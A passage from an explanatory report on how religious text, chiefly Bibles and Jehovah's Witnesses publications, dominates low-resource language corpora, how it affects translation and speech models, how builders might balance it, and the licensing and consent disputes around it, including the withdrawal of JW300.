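| Only web text, chat logs and translation data | 7 | 81.6% | 5.4 |

The languages with only Bible text gained less than half as much as the seven with more varied text. This makes sense, because the method compares different kinds of text in a language, and there is little to compare when the training text is all scripture. In the experiment with Bible text alone, most gains were below one point, and the score on news and Wikipedia fell slightly for languages with less text.

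A second version of ConLID compares sentences mainly with others of the same domain and script, such as a Bible verse in one language with a Bible verse in another. It should therefore have been better at ignoring religious content, but it scored 89.6% on the Declaration, compared with 90.1% for the simpler version and 89.3% for standard training.

Foroutan and colleagues point out that many languages whose only training data was the Bible still scored fairly well on the Declaration. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between related languages, such as two varieties of Quechua in Ecuador.

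In FineWeb2, ConLID and GlotLID gave the same label to 59% of documents in 273 languages with little training text, compared with 91% in 1,396 others. Foroutan and colleagues think ConLID is probably right in many cases where the two disagree, but the documents have no verified labels. The researchers did not report whether relabelling FineWeb2 with ConLID would lower the religious share.

### Quality limits based on scripture

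FineWeb2 may also favour religious text when filtering, because it uses Bible text to set the thresholds for its line and word rules in many languages without a Wikipedia.

Suppose that in 90% of a language's scripture passages, at least 80% of lines end in punctuation. A rule set to cut off the lowest 10% of these passages would reject any page below 80%. A news page with headlines, dates and photo captions might have only 60% and fail, while a Bible chapter would nearly always pass. This inference is untested, and nobody has published a comparison of how often the filters reject religious and other pages in these languages.

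The lists of distinctive words could have a similar effect, because the list for a Bible-only language can contain only words that occur in scripture. An ordinary news article would often pass anyway, because it needs only one listed word and the list may include common grammatical words. The risk is higher when a language shares its grammatical words with a close relative, because its list then has to rely on rarer words. Speakers checked this filter in three languages, all of which have a Wikipedia, so the check did not include a Bible-only language.

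Researchers could test both effects without training a model. They could apply Penedo and colleagues' list of Bible sites to FineWeb2's unfiltered and final versions, then check whether filtering raised or lowered each language's religious share.

### Islamic, Buddhist and other religious text

The only sources named in the counts for FineWeb2 and MADLAD-400 are Christian, and GlotCC's list covers other religions poorly. None of the three gives a share for Islamic, Buddhist or Hindu text. A corpus with little Christian text from well-known sites can therefore have a low figure in these studies even if it contains a lot of other religious writing.

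Kudugunta and colleagues found Qur'an translations in their parallel text for several languages. *SiPaKosa* (2026) describes a corpus of Buddhist texts in Sinhala and Pali, assembled for the study of those texts. Neither source estimates how much Islamic or Buddhist writing a web crawl contains.

Scripture from other religions may also add a different number of pages. The Qur'an has 114 chapters, so at one page per chapter it adds about a tenth as many pages as a complete Protestant Bible. Sermons, legal opinions and news from religious organisations could add far more pages, and a list of scripture sites would miss them.

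### Religious varieties of Indonesian

Large languages can have the opposite problem. FineWeb2 has 100 million Indonesian documents, too many for scripture to dominate, but religious minorities may have written very few of them. *The Indonesian Religiolect Corpus* (Sachs, 2026) studies this using the concept of a religiolect, a variety of a language that a religious community has shaped and that its members also use outside worship.

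Some differences between Muslim and Christian usage in Indonesia are subtle. Both groups use the words "Allah" and "Tuhan". For Muslims, "Allah" is God's name and "Tuhan" is the general word for a deity, while for Christians, "Allah" is the general word and "Tuhan" can refer specifically to their God. In reports of floods, a Muslim text calls the disaster "musibah", a word from Arabic, while a Protestant one addresses the victims as brothers and sisters.

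Sachs collected 3 million sentences from about 100 websites of Muslim, Catholic and Protestant institutions and removed references to specific Bible and Qur'an verses. He then fine-tuned IndoBERT, an Indonesian language model, to tell which community a sentence came from, using equal numbers of sentences from each.

| Community | Sentences in the corpus | Websites (approximate) | Correctly identified |
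|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1,455,454 | 27 | 91.7% |
| Catholic | 797,131 | 30 | 86.4% |
| Protestant | 760,587 | 44 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Nearly half of the errors came from confusing Catholic and Protestant sentences, which share much of their religious vocabulary.

The high accuracy may reflect the names, topics or house style of particular websites rather than a way of speaking, because Sachs divided the data by sentence and does not report keeping training and test websites separate. Explicit words such as "Gereja" (church) also make many sentences easy to identify. A better test of whether the varieties differ beyond their religious vocabulary would remove such words and use websites excluded from training.

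Sachs argues that models trained on general web text may default to secular or mainly Muslim Indonesian and treat Christian usage as unusual. This is plausible because nearly 90% of Indonesians are Muslim, so even a corpus that matched the population would contain relatively little Christian writing. But the study did not measure how much of each variety a general corpus contains. Its own corpus can't be used to estimate this, because Sachs limited the amount of Muslim text to keep the three groups from becoming too unequal.

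## What heavy religious content does to trained models

A model trained mostly on scripture might handle everyday language poorly, insert religious wording into unrelated text, or take on a religious outlook. Experiments with translation and speech recognition support the first possibility. Researchers have found examples of models inserting religious wording, but these seem uncommon when the input is clear, ordinary language. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model takes on a religious outlook in a lower-resourced language.

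Nearly all of the experiments used Bibles or Jehovah's Witnesses publications that researchers had collected on purpose. A web-crawled corpus with a high share of religious text usually also contains noise, which has its own effects.

### Translating everyday sentences

The most direct test varied the share of Bible text in the training data. *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, compares two models, TowerInstruct and T5S, on translation into Spanish from Yucatec Maya, a language of south-eastern Mexico. The models were fine-tuned under seven conditions, ranging from no Bible text to only Bible text. Translation quality fell with every increase in the Bible's share for TowerInstruct, and less regularly for T5S. Larger amounts of mostly biblical data did not help either model.

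The thesis recommends text that comes from the community and matches the intended use, even when data is scarce. This is good advice for a developer who can choose between a Bible verse and an everyday sentence. More often, a developer has only a few everyday sentences, and adding a Bible to them can help.

In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) tested this with Guarani Mbya, which about 8,000 people speak, mostly in southern Brazil. They fine-tuned a German-to-English translation model on New Testament verses, on everyday sentences (from a dictionary, short stories and teaching texts), or on both. The table gives average BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

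| Training data | Score on everyday sentences | Score on Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| No Guarani Mbya | 1 | 1 |
| 6,340 Bible verses | 7 | 24 |
| 3,155 everyday sentences | 11 | 3 |
| Verses first, then everyday sentences | 15 | 11 |
| Both at once | 15 | 28 |

The everyday sentences were far more useful than the verses for translating other everyday sentences. Training on 1,000 of them gave a score of 7, the same as training on all 6,340 verses. But adding the verses to the full set of everyday sentences raised the score from 11 to 15. Verses in related languages were no substitute for more Guarani Mbya text, as a model fine-tuned on 162,225 verses in 39 Indigenous languages scored 6.

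Adding a few hundred everyday sentences can also improve translation models trained mostly on religious text. In *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) trained models to translate between English or Portuguese and Guinea-Bissau Creole, the language for which none of the filters in Google's 2020 crawl worked. The training data was about 36,000 passages from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine. On 1,000 sentences from a dictionary, these models had an average BLEU score of 4.2. Adding 300 to 600 other sentences from the same dictionary to the training data, in some cases repeated several times, raised the average by 4.0 to 6.7 points.

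A native speaker saw much less improvement. In each direction, the speaker rated 25 translations from the religious-only models and 25 from models also trained on 600 dictionary sentences. The two sets got very similar ratings for accuracy and fluency. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for the difference to show. The models may also have picked up the dictionary's short, simple style, which would raise the BLEU score without making the translations much more useful. The Guarani Mbya results may have the same problem, because the everyday training and test sentences came from the same sources.

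The amount and range of religious text matter too. A model trained only on the Bible scored 2.2 when translating general text into Yoruba and 1.4 when translating from it. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) attributes these low scores to the small amount of data. Adding JW300, a much larger collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts that covers more subjects, brought the scores to about 8 and 11. Adding general text as well raised them to about 11 and 14.

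### Transcribing everyday speech

Missionary organisations have also recorded the Bible in many languages, and for some of these the recordings are the largest source of transcribed speech. *Faithful Transcription* (Le Ferrand, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) used such recordings to train speech recognition in nine languages. Five are endangered: Amis, Tsou and Rukai in Taiwan, Bribri in Costa Rica, and Quechua in the Andes. The other four are Bambara, Swahili, Fongbe and Iban.

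They fine-tuned the same multilingual speech model on different recordings and measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For five languages, they had two sources of non-Bible speech, such as fieldwork recordings and sentences read aloud, so they could compare training on the Bible with training on a different non-Bible source. For these languages, the table averages the results on both sources.

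| Language | Same source as the test | Other non-Bible source | Bible only | Bible and same source, mixed | Bible first, then same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amis | 18% | 33% | 52% | 24% | 16% |
| Tsou | 32% | 50% | 64% | 39% | 24% |
| Bambara | 40% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 42% |
| Rukai | 40% | 73% | 70% | 53% | 38% |
| Swahili | 24% | 42% | 67% | 31% | 23% |
| Bribri | 88% | – | 88% | 91% | 86% |
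| Quechua | 81% | – | 92% | 85% | 57% |
| Fongbe | 27% | – | 61% | 52% | 19% |
| Iban | 19% | – | 44% | 20% | 16% |

The Bible-only models did well on Bible recordings, with error rates of 3 to 18%. A developer who tested such a model only on held-out Bible chapters would therefore greatly overestimate how well it transcribes a conversation.

Some of the loss would have occurred with any change of source. Across the first five languages, the average error rate was 31% for models trained on the same source as the test, 53% for those trained on the other non-Bible source and 66% for those trained on the Bible. About 22 points of the 35-point gap came from switching sources, and the other 13 were specific to the Bible recordings. In Rukai, models trained on the Bible did slightly better than those trained on the other source.

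The effect of the Bible recordings depended heavily on the order of training. When Le Ferrand and colleagues mixed all of them with the non-Bible speech, results were worse than without the Bible in 12 of 14 comparisons. But continuing the speech model's general training on the Bible, then fine-tuning it on non-Bible speech, improved results in all but two comparisons, one of the two tests in Swahili and one in Bambara. The largest gain was in Quechua, which had less than four hours of non-Bible speech.

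In Guarani Mbya translation, by contrast, mixing worked as well as training in two steps. One possible reason is that the Bible made up less of the mixture. The Guarani Mbya data had two verses for every everyday sentence, while the Bible made up as much as 97% of the mixed speech data in Bribri. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't show whether the balance of the data was the cause.

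### Possible causes of the loss

A lack of data cannot explain the speech results, because the Bible recordings were at least twice as long as the non-Bible ones in every language. In Amis, Rukai and Swahili, training on a small part of the Bible recordings gave slightly lower error rates on non-Bible speech than training on all of them. In the other six languages, training on all of them gave lower error rates than training on a small part, but no lower than training on the much shorter non-Bible recordings, except in Bribri, where both models failed.

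Vocabulary probably matters. Error rates were lower when more of the words in a test also appeared in the training transcripts, with a correlation of −0.71 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The Bible shared little vocabulary with the non-Bible tests in any language. But recordings from the same source also tend to share speakers, microphones and speaking style, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

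Le Ferrand and colleagues also point out that the Bible texts have fewer different words for their length, but this is weak evidence because any text repeats more words as it gets longer. The Bambara figures are more convincing because the longer text has fewer different words even in total. The New Testament has about 3,800 in a text of 197,000 words, while recordings of traditional storytellers have 5,600 in only 94,000. In Swahili, however, the New Testament's vocabulary is about as varied as that of one of the non-Bible sources, yet the Bible-only model made nearly three times as many errors on that source as the model trained on it. This may be because the New Testament's vocabulary, though varied, doesn't suit news and everyday subjects.

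A list of the missing words is not enough to fix the problem, at least in translation. When Rowe and colleagues added 1,983 dictionary words to their religious text, scores barely changed, but 300 full sentences from the same dictionary helped a great deal. This suggests that models need examples of the words in ordinary sentences.

The voice is another likely reason that religious data transfers poorly. Bible recordings typically have only a few readers, often a single man, reading theatrically in a studio. A model trained on one clear voice may perform poorly with other speakers and background noise. But the voice can't be the only reason, because translation models, which work with text, also did worse after training mainly on the Bible.

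The speech system chose between possible transcriptions using statistics on three-word sequences in the transcripts of its training recordings. After training on the Bible, it would therefore also have favoured sequences that occur in the Bible. Replacing only these statistics with ones from ordinary text would show how much of the error they cause. To separate the effect of the reader's voice from that of the wording, researchers could record many people reading Bible verses and the original Bible reader reading everyday sentences. Le Ferrand and colleagues ran neither test and say the cause remains unclear.

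Recordings of a single studio voice can be an advantage when training a model to produce speech rather than transcribe it. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta project that used New Testament recordings to build speech technology for 1,107 languages. In 61 of them, the team had its text-to-speech models read Bible and Wikipedia text, then transcribed the audio with speech recognition and checked the result against the original text. The share of wrong characters was 11.1% for Bible text and 11.3% for Wikipedia text.

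Much less is known about language models trained on text alone. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (Azunre, Osei and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Alabi and colleagues on Twi, a language of Ghana. Alabi and colleagues trained word representations on the Asante Bible, on the Bible plus the Twi Wikipedia, and on both plus JW300, then checked how closely the results matched people's judgements of which words are similar. The Bible with Wikipedia did best, even though the Wikipedia text was noisier. But Azunre and colleagues got a better result with the same method by training only on JW300, which is also religious. Its articles cover a wide range of topics, so variety may matter more than whether the source is religious.

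### Biblical names and phrases in unrelated output

Azunre and colleagues also found religious wording in a model's output. They used JW300 to adapt BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to Twi. For a sentence meaning "This presented a difficult problem for ___", one version's five most likely answers were "me", "Adam", "him", "the house" and "Satan".

They attribute this at least partly to the training data and warn users about the models' religious bias. Two of five answers is a striking result, but it comes from a single sentence. In the only other example they published, about a situation that affected someone's father, none of the five completions was a biblical name. The model's vocabulary may also have contributed to the result. It was multilingual and not made for Twi, and the model filled each blank with a single token. Any Twi word that the vocabulary splits into several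 tokens therefore could not appear as an answer, while "Adam" and "Satan" evidently could. A fairer test would use hundreds of sentences and compare the model with one trained on non-religious Twi.

Google Translate produced more dramatic examples. In July 2018, *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) covered odd translations that users had been sharing online. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a message about the end times and the return of Jesus. Translating a repeated "ag" from Somali produced references to the "sons of Gershon" and to cubits, an ancient unit of length, both of which occur in the Old Testament.

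Some users blamed demons, and others suspected that Google had trained the system on private messages. A Google spokesperson denied the second theory and said that the system was turning nonsense into nonsense. Alexander Rush, a Harvard researcher, explained that neural translation systems learn to produce fluent sentences whatever they receive, so meaningless input can produce a fluent but unrelated sentence. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies noted that the strangest results came from languages with little translated text, including Somali, Hawaiian and Maori. If Google had used Bibles to train the system for them, the system might fall back on biblical passages.

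Google declined to say whether its training data included religious texts, so Colbath's explanation remains unconfirmed, though the resemblance to particular verses supports it. The episode is weak evidence about ordinary use because people had searched for strange results and shared the most striking ones. Nobody counted how often nonsense input produced religious text or checked whether real sentences did too.

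Domingues and colleagues checked their Guarani Mbya model's English translations of 300 everyday sentences for biblical wording. They used the version trained on Bible verses and everyday sentences at the same time. The word "Jesus" appeared for no reason in two translations. For example, a sentence meaning "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus". Another 12 contained wording that might be biblical, such as "he washed his feet", for a total of 14, or 4.7%.

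The two clear cases are 0.7% of the outputs, but with a sample of 300 the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.4%. Many of the 12 other cases are doubtful, including a sentence about a dove and one about a bagel. The researchers also knew which model had produced them. The 14 outputs averaged a BLEU score of about 9, compared with 15 for the whole test. Biblical wording therefore tended to appear when the translation was already going wrong, as it did when Google's system was given nonsense input.

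### Two larger measurements

Pratap and colleagues looked for religious wording in the output of speech recognition models for 51 languages. They had no speakers of most of these languages, so they flagged words that were at least twice as common in the New Testament data as in text from Common Crawl. They then used two sets of models, one trained on New Testament recordings and the other on Wikipedia readings, to transcribe recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles. Flagged words made up a slightly larger share of the output from the models trained on the New Testament, by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

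The lists contained many words that aren't religious. The English one included "you", "that" and "they", and a Mongolian speaker judged most of the suspect Mongolian words to be ordinary vocabulary. Differences in common words like these could hide a small change in religious ones, or make up most of the 0.7 points. In Persian, one of the languages with the largest differences, the Bible-trained model wrongly produced the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" only four times in the entire test. It also produced the word for "hand" 15 times more often than the other model.

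The results suggest that speech recognition models rarely insert religious words, but the recording largely determines their output. A model that writes a story or answers a question has far more opportunity to use wording from its training data.

Translation falls somewhere in between, and the Yucatec Maya thesis found little biblical influence there. One of its two methods uses BETO, a Spanish language model, to check whether the translations are unusually close in meaning to biblical Spanish. The change was negligible for both models in every condition except when T5S was trained only on a subset of the Bible data. The translations still got worse as the Bible's share rose, so a model can get worse at everyday translation without sounding biblical.

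But a measure of overall similarity could miss an occasional stray religious reference. If two sentences in 300 mention Jesus for no reason, the average hardly changes, though a user would notice those two. The models also already knew Spanish and were learning to understand Maya, whereas a model that has to write in a language it knows mainly from scripture may be more likely to use biblical phrases. The Twi model had to do this, as did Rowe and colleagues' models when translating into Guinea-Bissau Creole, but neither team measured how often religious wording appeared.

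The thesis also includes a survey of 84 Yucatec Maya speakers. They broadly supported developing machine translation but were concerned about who controls the data, training text with colonial origins, and outsiders extracting the community's knowledge. These concerns would remain even if drift were low.

### A test for biblical phrases

The thesis's second method looks for particular phrases using the log-likelihood ratio. This statistic shows whether a phrase is more common in one text than another by more than chance would explain. Suppose a phrase occurs *a* times in a text of *N*₁ words and *b* times in a text of *N*₂ words. If both texts used it at the same rate, the expected number in the first would be

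*E*₁ = *N*₁(*a* + *b*) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂)

and the expected number in the second, *E*₂, would have *N*₂ in place of the first *N*₁. The statistic compares the real counts with the expected ones:

*G* = 2 × (*a* ln(*a*/*E*₁) + *b* ln(*b*/*E*₂))

Suppose "and it came to pass" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words from a Bible-trained model and 10 times in 10,000 words from a model trained on other text. If the two models used the phrase equally often, the expected count would be 20 in each. *G* is then 2 × (30 ln 1.5 + 10 ln 0.5), or about 10.5. Under that assumption, a value this high would occur about once in 800 comparisons.

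With counts of 3 and 1, the ratio is the same but *G* is only about 1, which could easily be chance. Researchers therefore need a lot of output to detect a rare phrase with this test. Checking many phrases can also produce false alarms. Among 10,000 phrases that both models use equally often, about 12 would reach 10.5 by chance, provided they are all common enough for the test to be accurate. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms.

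The formula also treats each use of a phrase as independent. If a model gets stuck and repeats one phrase 20 times in a single answer, *G* will be high even if the other answers are normal. Counting the number of answers that contain the phrase avoids this. Comparing a model's output with modern news could also flag old-fashioned words that come from other books, so the best comparison is the output of the same model trained without the Bible, given the same input.

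### Whether models take on a religious outlook

A model with a religious outlook might show it without using religious words, for example by explaining a failed harvest as a punishment for wrongdoing. Hutchinson (2024) argues in *Modeling the Sacred* that this kind of influence is a reason for care, because religious texts express cultural values, models tend to reproduce the values in their training data, and many translations of scripture exist to attract new followers. This argument is based on how models learn in general, not on measurements of the effect of a Bible-heavy corpus.

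Research on current chat models has found uneven treatment of religions. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that commercial models answered users who were considering some changes of religion more positively than users considering the same change in reverse. The paper doesn't call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and what they demand of members. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models simulated debates between followers of four religions. Christianity won disproportionately often, whether the prompts were in Arabic, English or Russian.

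Neither result shows how a corpus full of scripture affects a model. Arabic, English and Russian all have enormous amounts of non-religious text online, so these preferences developed without Bible pages dominating the training data. They could come from the wider web or from the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Favouring one religion is also different from believing it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested six models from five developers and found that, when asked directly, they considered religious beliefs very unlikely to be true. Their answers still varied with who was speaking and whether the subject was religious or scientific. The paper offers two possible explanations. Models may have learned from their training text that religious writing often treats mystery as meaningful while scientific writing treats it as a gap to fill, or developers may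 have trained them to treat faith respectfully. The experiment could not separate these explanations because doing so would require testing the same models before and after chatbot training.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that four small open models learned beliefs from text that expressed them indirectly. The effect remained after test situations that closely resembled the training examples were removed. This makes the third claim more plausible, but the Bible is mostly stories, laws, letters and poetry rather than first-person reactions, so it may have a different effect.

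The claim is especially hard to test in the languages where it matters most. A model trained only on a few hundred Bible pages can't write well enough to express any outlook. A large multilingual model can, but it has learned mostly from other languages, and developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Its answers in a small language might therefore reflect English text and the developers' choices more than the Bible text in that language.

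### An experiment that would separate wording from outlook

A better test would use a language with enough text to control the religious share, such as Swahili:

1. Take an open multilingual model before its chatbot training and continue training copies of it on Swahili. Give every copy the same number of words, but set the religious share at 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of words.
2. Train two more groups as controls. One gets 90% parliamentary debates, to show what any narrow corpus does. The other gets 90% Islamic text, to show whether the effect depends on the religion.
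3. Test the models, give them all the same non-religious chatbot training, and test them again.
4. Ask questions that don't mention religion, in both Swahili and English. Some should have a correct answer and others should call for a judgement, such as whether to forgive a neighbour's debt.
5. Have Swahili speakers rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and answer the same questions themselves.

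The amount of available scripture limits the design. The Swahili New Testament that Le Ferrand and colleagues used has about 137,000 words, so at a share of 90% the whole training set would have only about 153,000. Repeating the text many times to enlarge the set would introduce another difference between the models. The Old Testament, sermons and religious magazines would add material, but the result would then apply to religious writing in general instead of scripture alone.

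The questions would need to test each claim separately. Factual questions and everyday translation would show whether the model has become less capable, and the phrase test would show whether its wording has become more biblical. A test of outlook should have the model choose between explanations that all avoid religious vocabulary, such as bad luck, poor planning or punishment for wrongdoing. If only the phrases changed, the model would have picked up a style. If its choices also shifted, and did so differently after Christian and Islamic text, that would be good evidence that it had absorbed some of the content.

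A single type of question would not be enough, because in the study of first-person reactions, six of ten models changed which belief they chose most often depending on the setting, even before any training. The speakers' own answers also matter, because many Swahili speakers are religious, and a model that never gave a religious explanation could be further from their views than one that sometimes did.

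To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 10% to 15% in religious explanations, researchers would need about 700 answers in each of the two groups they compare. They would also need to repeat the training several times at each share of religious text. Otherwise, they could mistake a random difference between two training runs for an effect of scripture.

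## Deciding what religious text to keep and what to add

Models trained mainly on scripture do poorly on everyday language, but adding a Bible to a small everyday corpus can help. A builder whose corpus is mostly religious can keep all the religious text, cap its share, use it only in an early stage of training, exclude it, or collect other text. The choice depends mainly on how much other text exists and what the model is for, unless the builder has no right to use the religious text.

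### The options for one small corpus

An invented corpus has 900 religious documents and 100 others. The table shows what one pass through the training data would contain under each option.

| Option | Documents seen | Different documents | Religious share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Cap at 75% | 400 | 400 | 75% |
| Cap at 50% | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Repeat the other documents nine times | 1,800 | 1,000 | 50% |
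| Keep 300 religious documents, repeat the others three times | 600 | 400 | 50% |
| Religious text first, then the rest | 900, then 100 | 1,000 | 100%, then 0% |
| Exclude religious text | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Collect 800 more non-religious documents | 1,800 | 1,800 | 50% |

Keeping everything takes no work and loses no text. It suits a model for translating scripture, or a language with almost nothing else online. It also suits a builder who publishes a corpus, provided that each religious document is labelled so users can remove what they don't want. But a developer who uses the corpus unfiltered will train a model on little except scripture.

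A cap is simple to apply. With *m* non-religious documents and a maximum religious share of *c*, the builder can keep

*m* × *c* / (1 − *c*)

religious documents. For a 50% cap, that is 100 of the 900, so the corpus shrinks by 80%. If the language had 5,000 other documents, the 900 religious ones would make up only 15%, and the cap would remove nothing. A cap is therefore most expensive in the languages where scripture dominates most. It fits a corpus that would still be large enough to train on afterwards.

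The effect of a cap also depends on whether it counts documents or words. If the religious documents average 700 words and the others 300, the capped corpus of 200 documents, half of them religious, is still 70% religious by words. A 50% cap on words would allow only about 43 religious documents.

Repeating the everyday documents balances the mix without discarding anything, but it adds no new everyday language. If training makes four passes, the model sees each everyday document 36 times and may memorise it instead of learning from it. FineWeb2 repeats some pages ten times and gains from it, though in languages with tens of millions of documents. *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) tested far more repetition by fine-tuning a model on the same English texts paired with translations into 115 languages. When the model was trained to translate into English, it saw each English sentence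 about 115 times per pass, and its translations got worse in every language pair. Nobody has established how much repetition between these two cases starts to do harm for a corpus of 100 documents. Repeating the everyday documents three times and keeping 300 religious ones is a compromise that a developer can test on a few held-out everyday documents.

Using scripture only in an early stage of training avoids discarding or repeating text. In speech recognition, this approach usually beat training without the Bible, while mixing all the data together usually did worse. The approach suits developers who control the whole training process and have some everyday text for the last stage. The evidence comes from fine-tuning existing speech and translation models, so the results may not hold for a language model trained from scratch.

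Excluding religious text makes sense when its owner has refused permission, when the language community objects, or when there is plenty of other text. In the invented corpus, excluding it would leave 100 documents, too few to train a useful model. Collecting more text is the only option that adds everyday language. 800 new documents of 300 words each would add 240,000 words.

### What speaks for scripture

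People translated scripture, usually with great care, and its verse numbers make it easy to match with translations in other languages. Few crawled pages have these advantages. *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022) points out that in several lower-resourced languages, scripture is the only text available with a translation. Much of the other text in these languages is boilerplate, bad machine translation or text in the wrong language, so removing the Bible can lower the average quality of a corpus.

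Only some Bible translations are free to use, though researchers often describe the Bible as free. *The eBible Corpus* (Åkerman, Baines and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,009 full or partial translations in 833 languages from a site that offers openly licensed Bibles. Only 84 were in the public domain, and 699 had a licence that forbids commercial use and the distribution of altered versions. A company would need to check the licence of each translation, even in a collection made for reuse.

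Careful translation also doesn't guarantee clean files. Åkerman and colleagues made 3.3 million character corrections in 220 of the translations, such as replacing Latin letters that had ended up in Cyrillic words. Most of these errors were invisible or barely visible to a reader, but a program would treat an affected word and its correct spelling as different words.

Scripture is the right training domain for Bible translators. Åkerman and colleagues report that translation is under way in over 3,000 languages, and they designed tests that follow the order in which teams usually work. In one test, a model trained on the Gospel of Mark translates Matthew. In another, a model trained on the whole New Testament translates early books of the Old Testament. Domain mismatch is a much smaller problem here because the model translates the same kind of text it was trained on.

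### Consent, colonial history and missionary use

A valid licence settles copyright, but it doesn't show whether the people concerned would agree to the use. Hutchinson found that researchers rarely discuss this. In August 2023, he searched for "bible" in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results because the search engine's counts varied. He checked the first 100 and found 88 relevant, of which 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language. Papers in the archive mostly described the Bible as large, convenient and available in many languages, and seldom mentioned that it is a religious text.

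His questions about provenance concern how a translation or recording was made. A builder may not know whether the translators were paid fairly, or whether the people who read the text aloud agreed to let others train a voice model on their recordings. Another concern is that buying the material from a missionary organisation may fund its religious work.

Sacredness matters because believers may find some uses or mistakes offensive. A mistranslated verse of the Qur'an can be a serious offence, whereas a wrong word in a product description is only a nuisance. Hutchinson notes that many papers use the Qur'an to test translation systems, but none of those he surveyed discusses this. Local customs can also apply to a Christian text. For example, recordings of the Bible in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, are subject to community rules about the voices of people who have died.

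Many translations into Indigenous languages are also products of colonial rule. In some places, missionaries made schooling and health care conditional on conversion. Hutchinson cites the legal scholar Mutua, who calls the effect of Christian and Islamic missions on Indigenous cultures cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this description fits some cases but may be too strong for others. The Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia, for example, reinterpreted the missions' Christianity, and some communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive.

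Missionary use is the most direct link between past and present, because translation software trained on existing Bibles can help missionaries produce the next one. That is the aim of Åkerman and colleagues, several of whom work at the Bible-translation organisation SIL International. They argue that Bible translations have helped communities standardise and revive their languages, and that the data gives researchers a starting point where they otherwise have none. Their paper came out before Hutchinson's and does not address whether a community wanted the translation.

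Pratap and colleagues at Meta asked Christian ethicists about using recordings of the New Testament, and report the conclusion that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for machine learning. They add that this does not apply to every religion, since the Qur'an, for instance, was originally not supposed to be translated. The ethicists' advice does not resolve the questions about colonial history and missionary use, which concern people who may not be Christian or whose communities had little choice about becoming so. Only those communities can answer these questions, and surveys like the one of Yucatec Maya speakers are rare.

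Hutchinson leaves each project to weigh the benefits and harms of using scripture, and does not say that researchers should stop using it. He asks them to discuss ethics in their papers, consider more than consequences, study how religious text differs from other domains, state their own cultural and religious position, and take the concerns of marginalised communities seriously. Someone building a corpus for one language can do all of this, including talking to speakers. Someone building a corpus in over a thousand languages cannot consult every community, but can at least record which documents are religious and where they came from.

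### The withdrawal of JW300

The history of JW300 shows what can happen when a field relies on one religious publisher. *JW300* (Agić and Vulić, 2019) released parallel text in over 300 languages, taken from the Jehovah's Witnesses website and mostly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. The corpus contained 109 million sentences in all, with an average of about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair.

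For many language pairs, JW300 was much larger than any other source of parallel text. Azunre and colleagues compared it with the rest of OPUS, a large public library of parallel text. For Afrikaans and Croatian, JW300 had 990,000 sentence pairs and the rest of OPUS had 300,000. For English and German, JW300 had only 2.1 million, against more than 100 million in the rest of OPUS. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used 459,871 pairs from JW300 and 30,760 from the Bible, so losing JW300 would remove over 90% of such a project's religious parallel text.

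Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build language technology, used it particularly heavily. Hackett recounts in a conference report for EIFL, an organisation that supports libraries, that young developers across the continent could choose a language, download the data and train a first translation model.

JW300's licence was vague from the start. Agić and Vulić's conference poster gave it as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", roughly a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. In 2021, Azunre and colleagues still described the data as free for non-commercial use. Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022) reported in *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* that it was no longer available because the copyright holders had not given permission to distribute it. Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, attribute the removal to a decision by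 the copyright holder. OPUS, which had offered JW300, has a policy of removing files as soon as someone questions their legality.

Masakhane had meanwhile asked CIPIT, a legal centre in Nairobi, whether it could use the data. CIPIT found that the website's copyright notice expressly prohibited text and data mining, the automatic analysis of large amounts of text. It then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and they declined. Kathleen Siminyu, a Masakhane researcher, called the answer "a blatant no" and said it had left a gap in the community.

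Researchers elsewhere might have had a stronger legal position. *Masakhane*, a legal case study of the dispute, explains that EU law lets research organisations mine text for scientific purposes even if a website's terms forbid it. Researchers in the United States could argue fair use. Kenya's exception for researchers is narrower, Hackett reports, and Ghana has none. Members of a network spanning many countries therefore faced unequal legal risk, and the researchers closest to the languages had some of the weakest protection.

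The accounts differ on what happened to the trained models. Hackett writes that they still exist, although Masakhane no longer uses the data. According to the case study, the dispute prevented members from deploying or sharing models trained on the data. Either way, a developer who wants to update such a model has to find new data.

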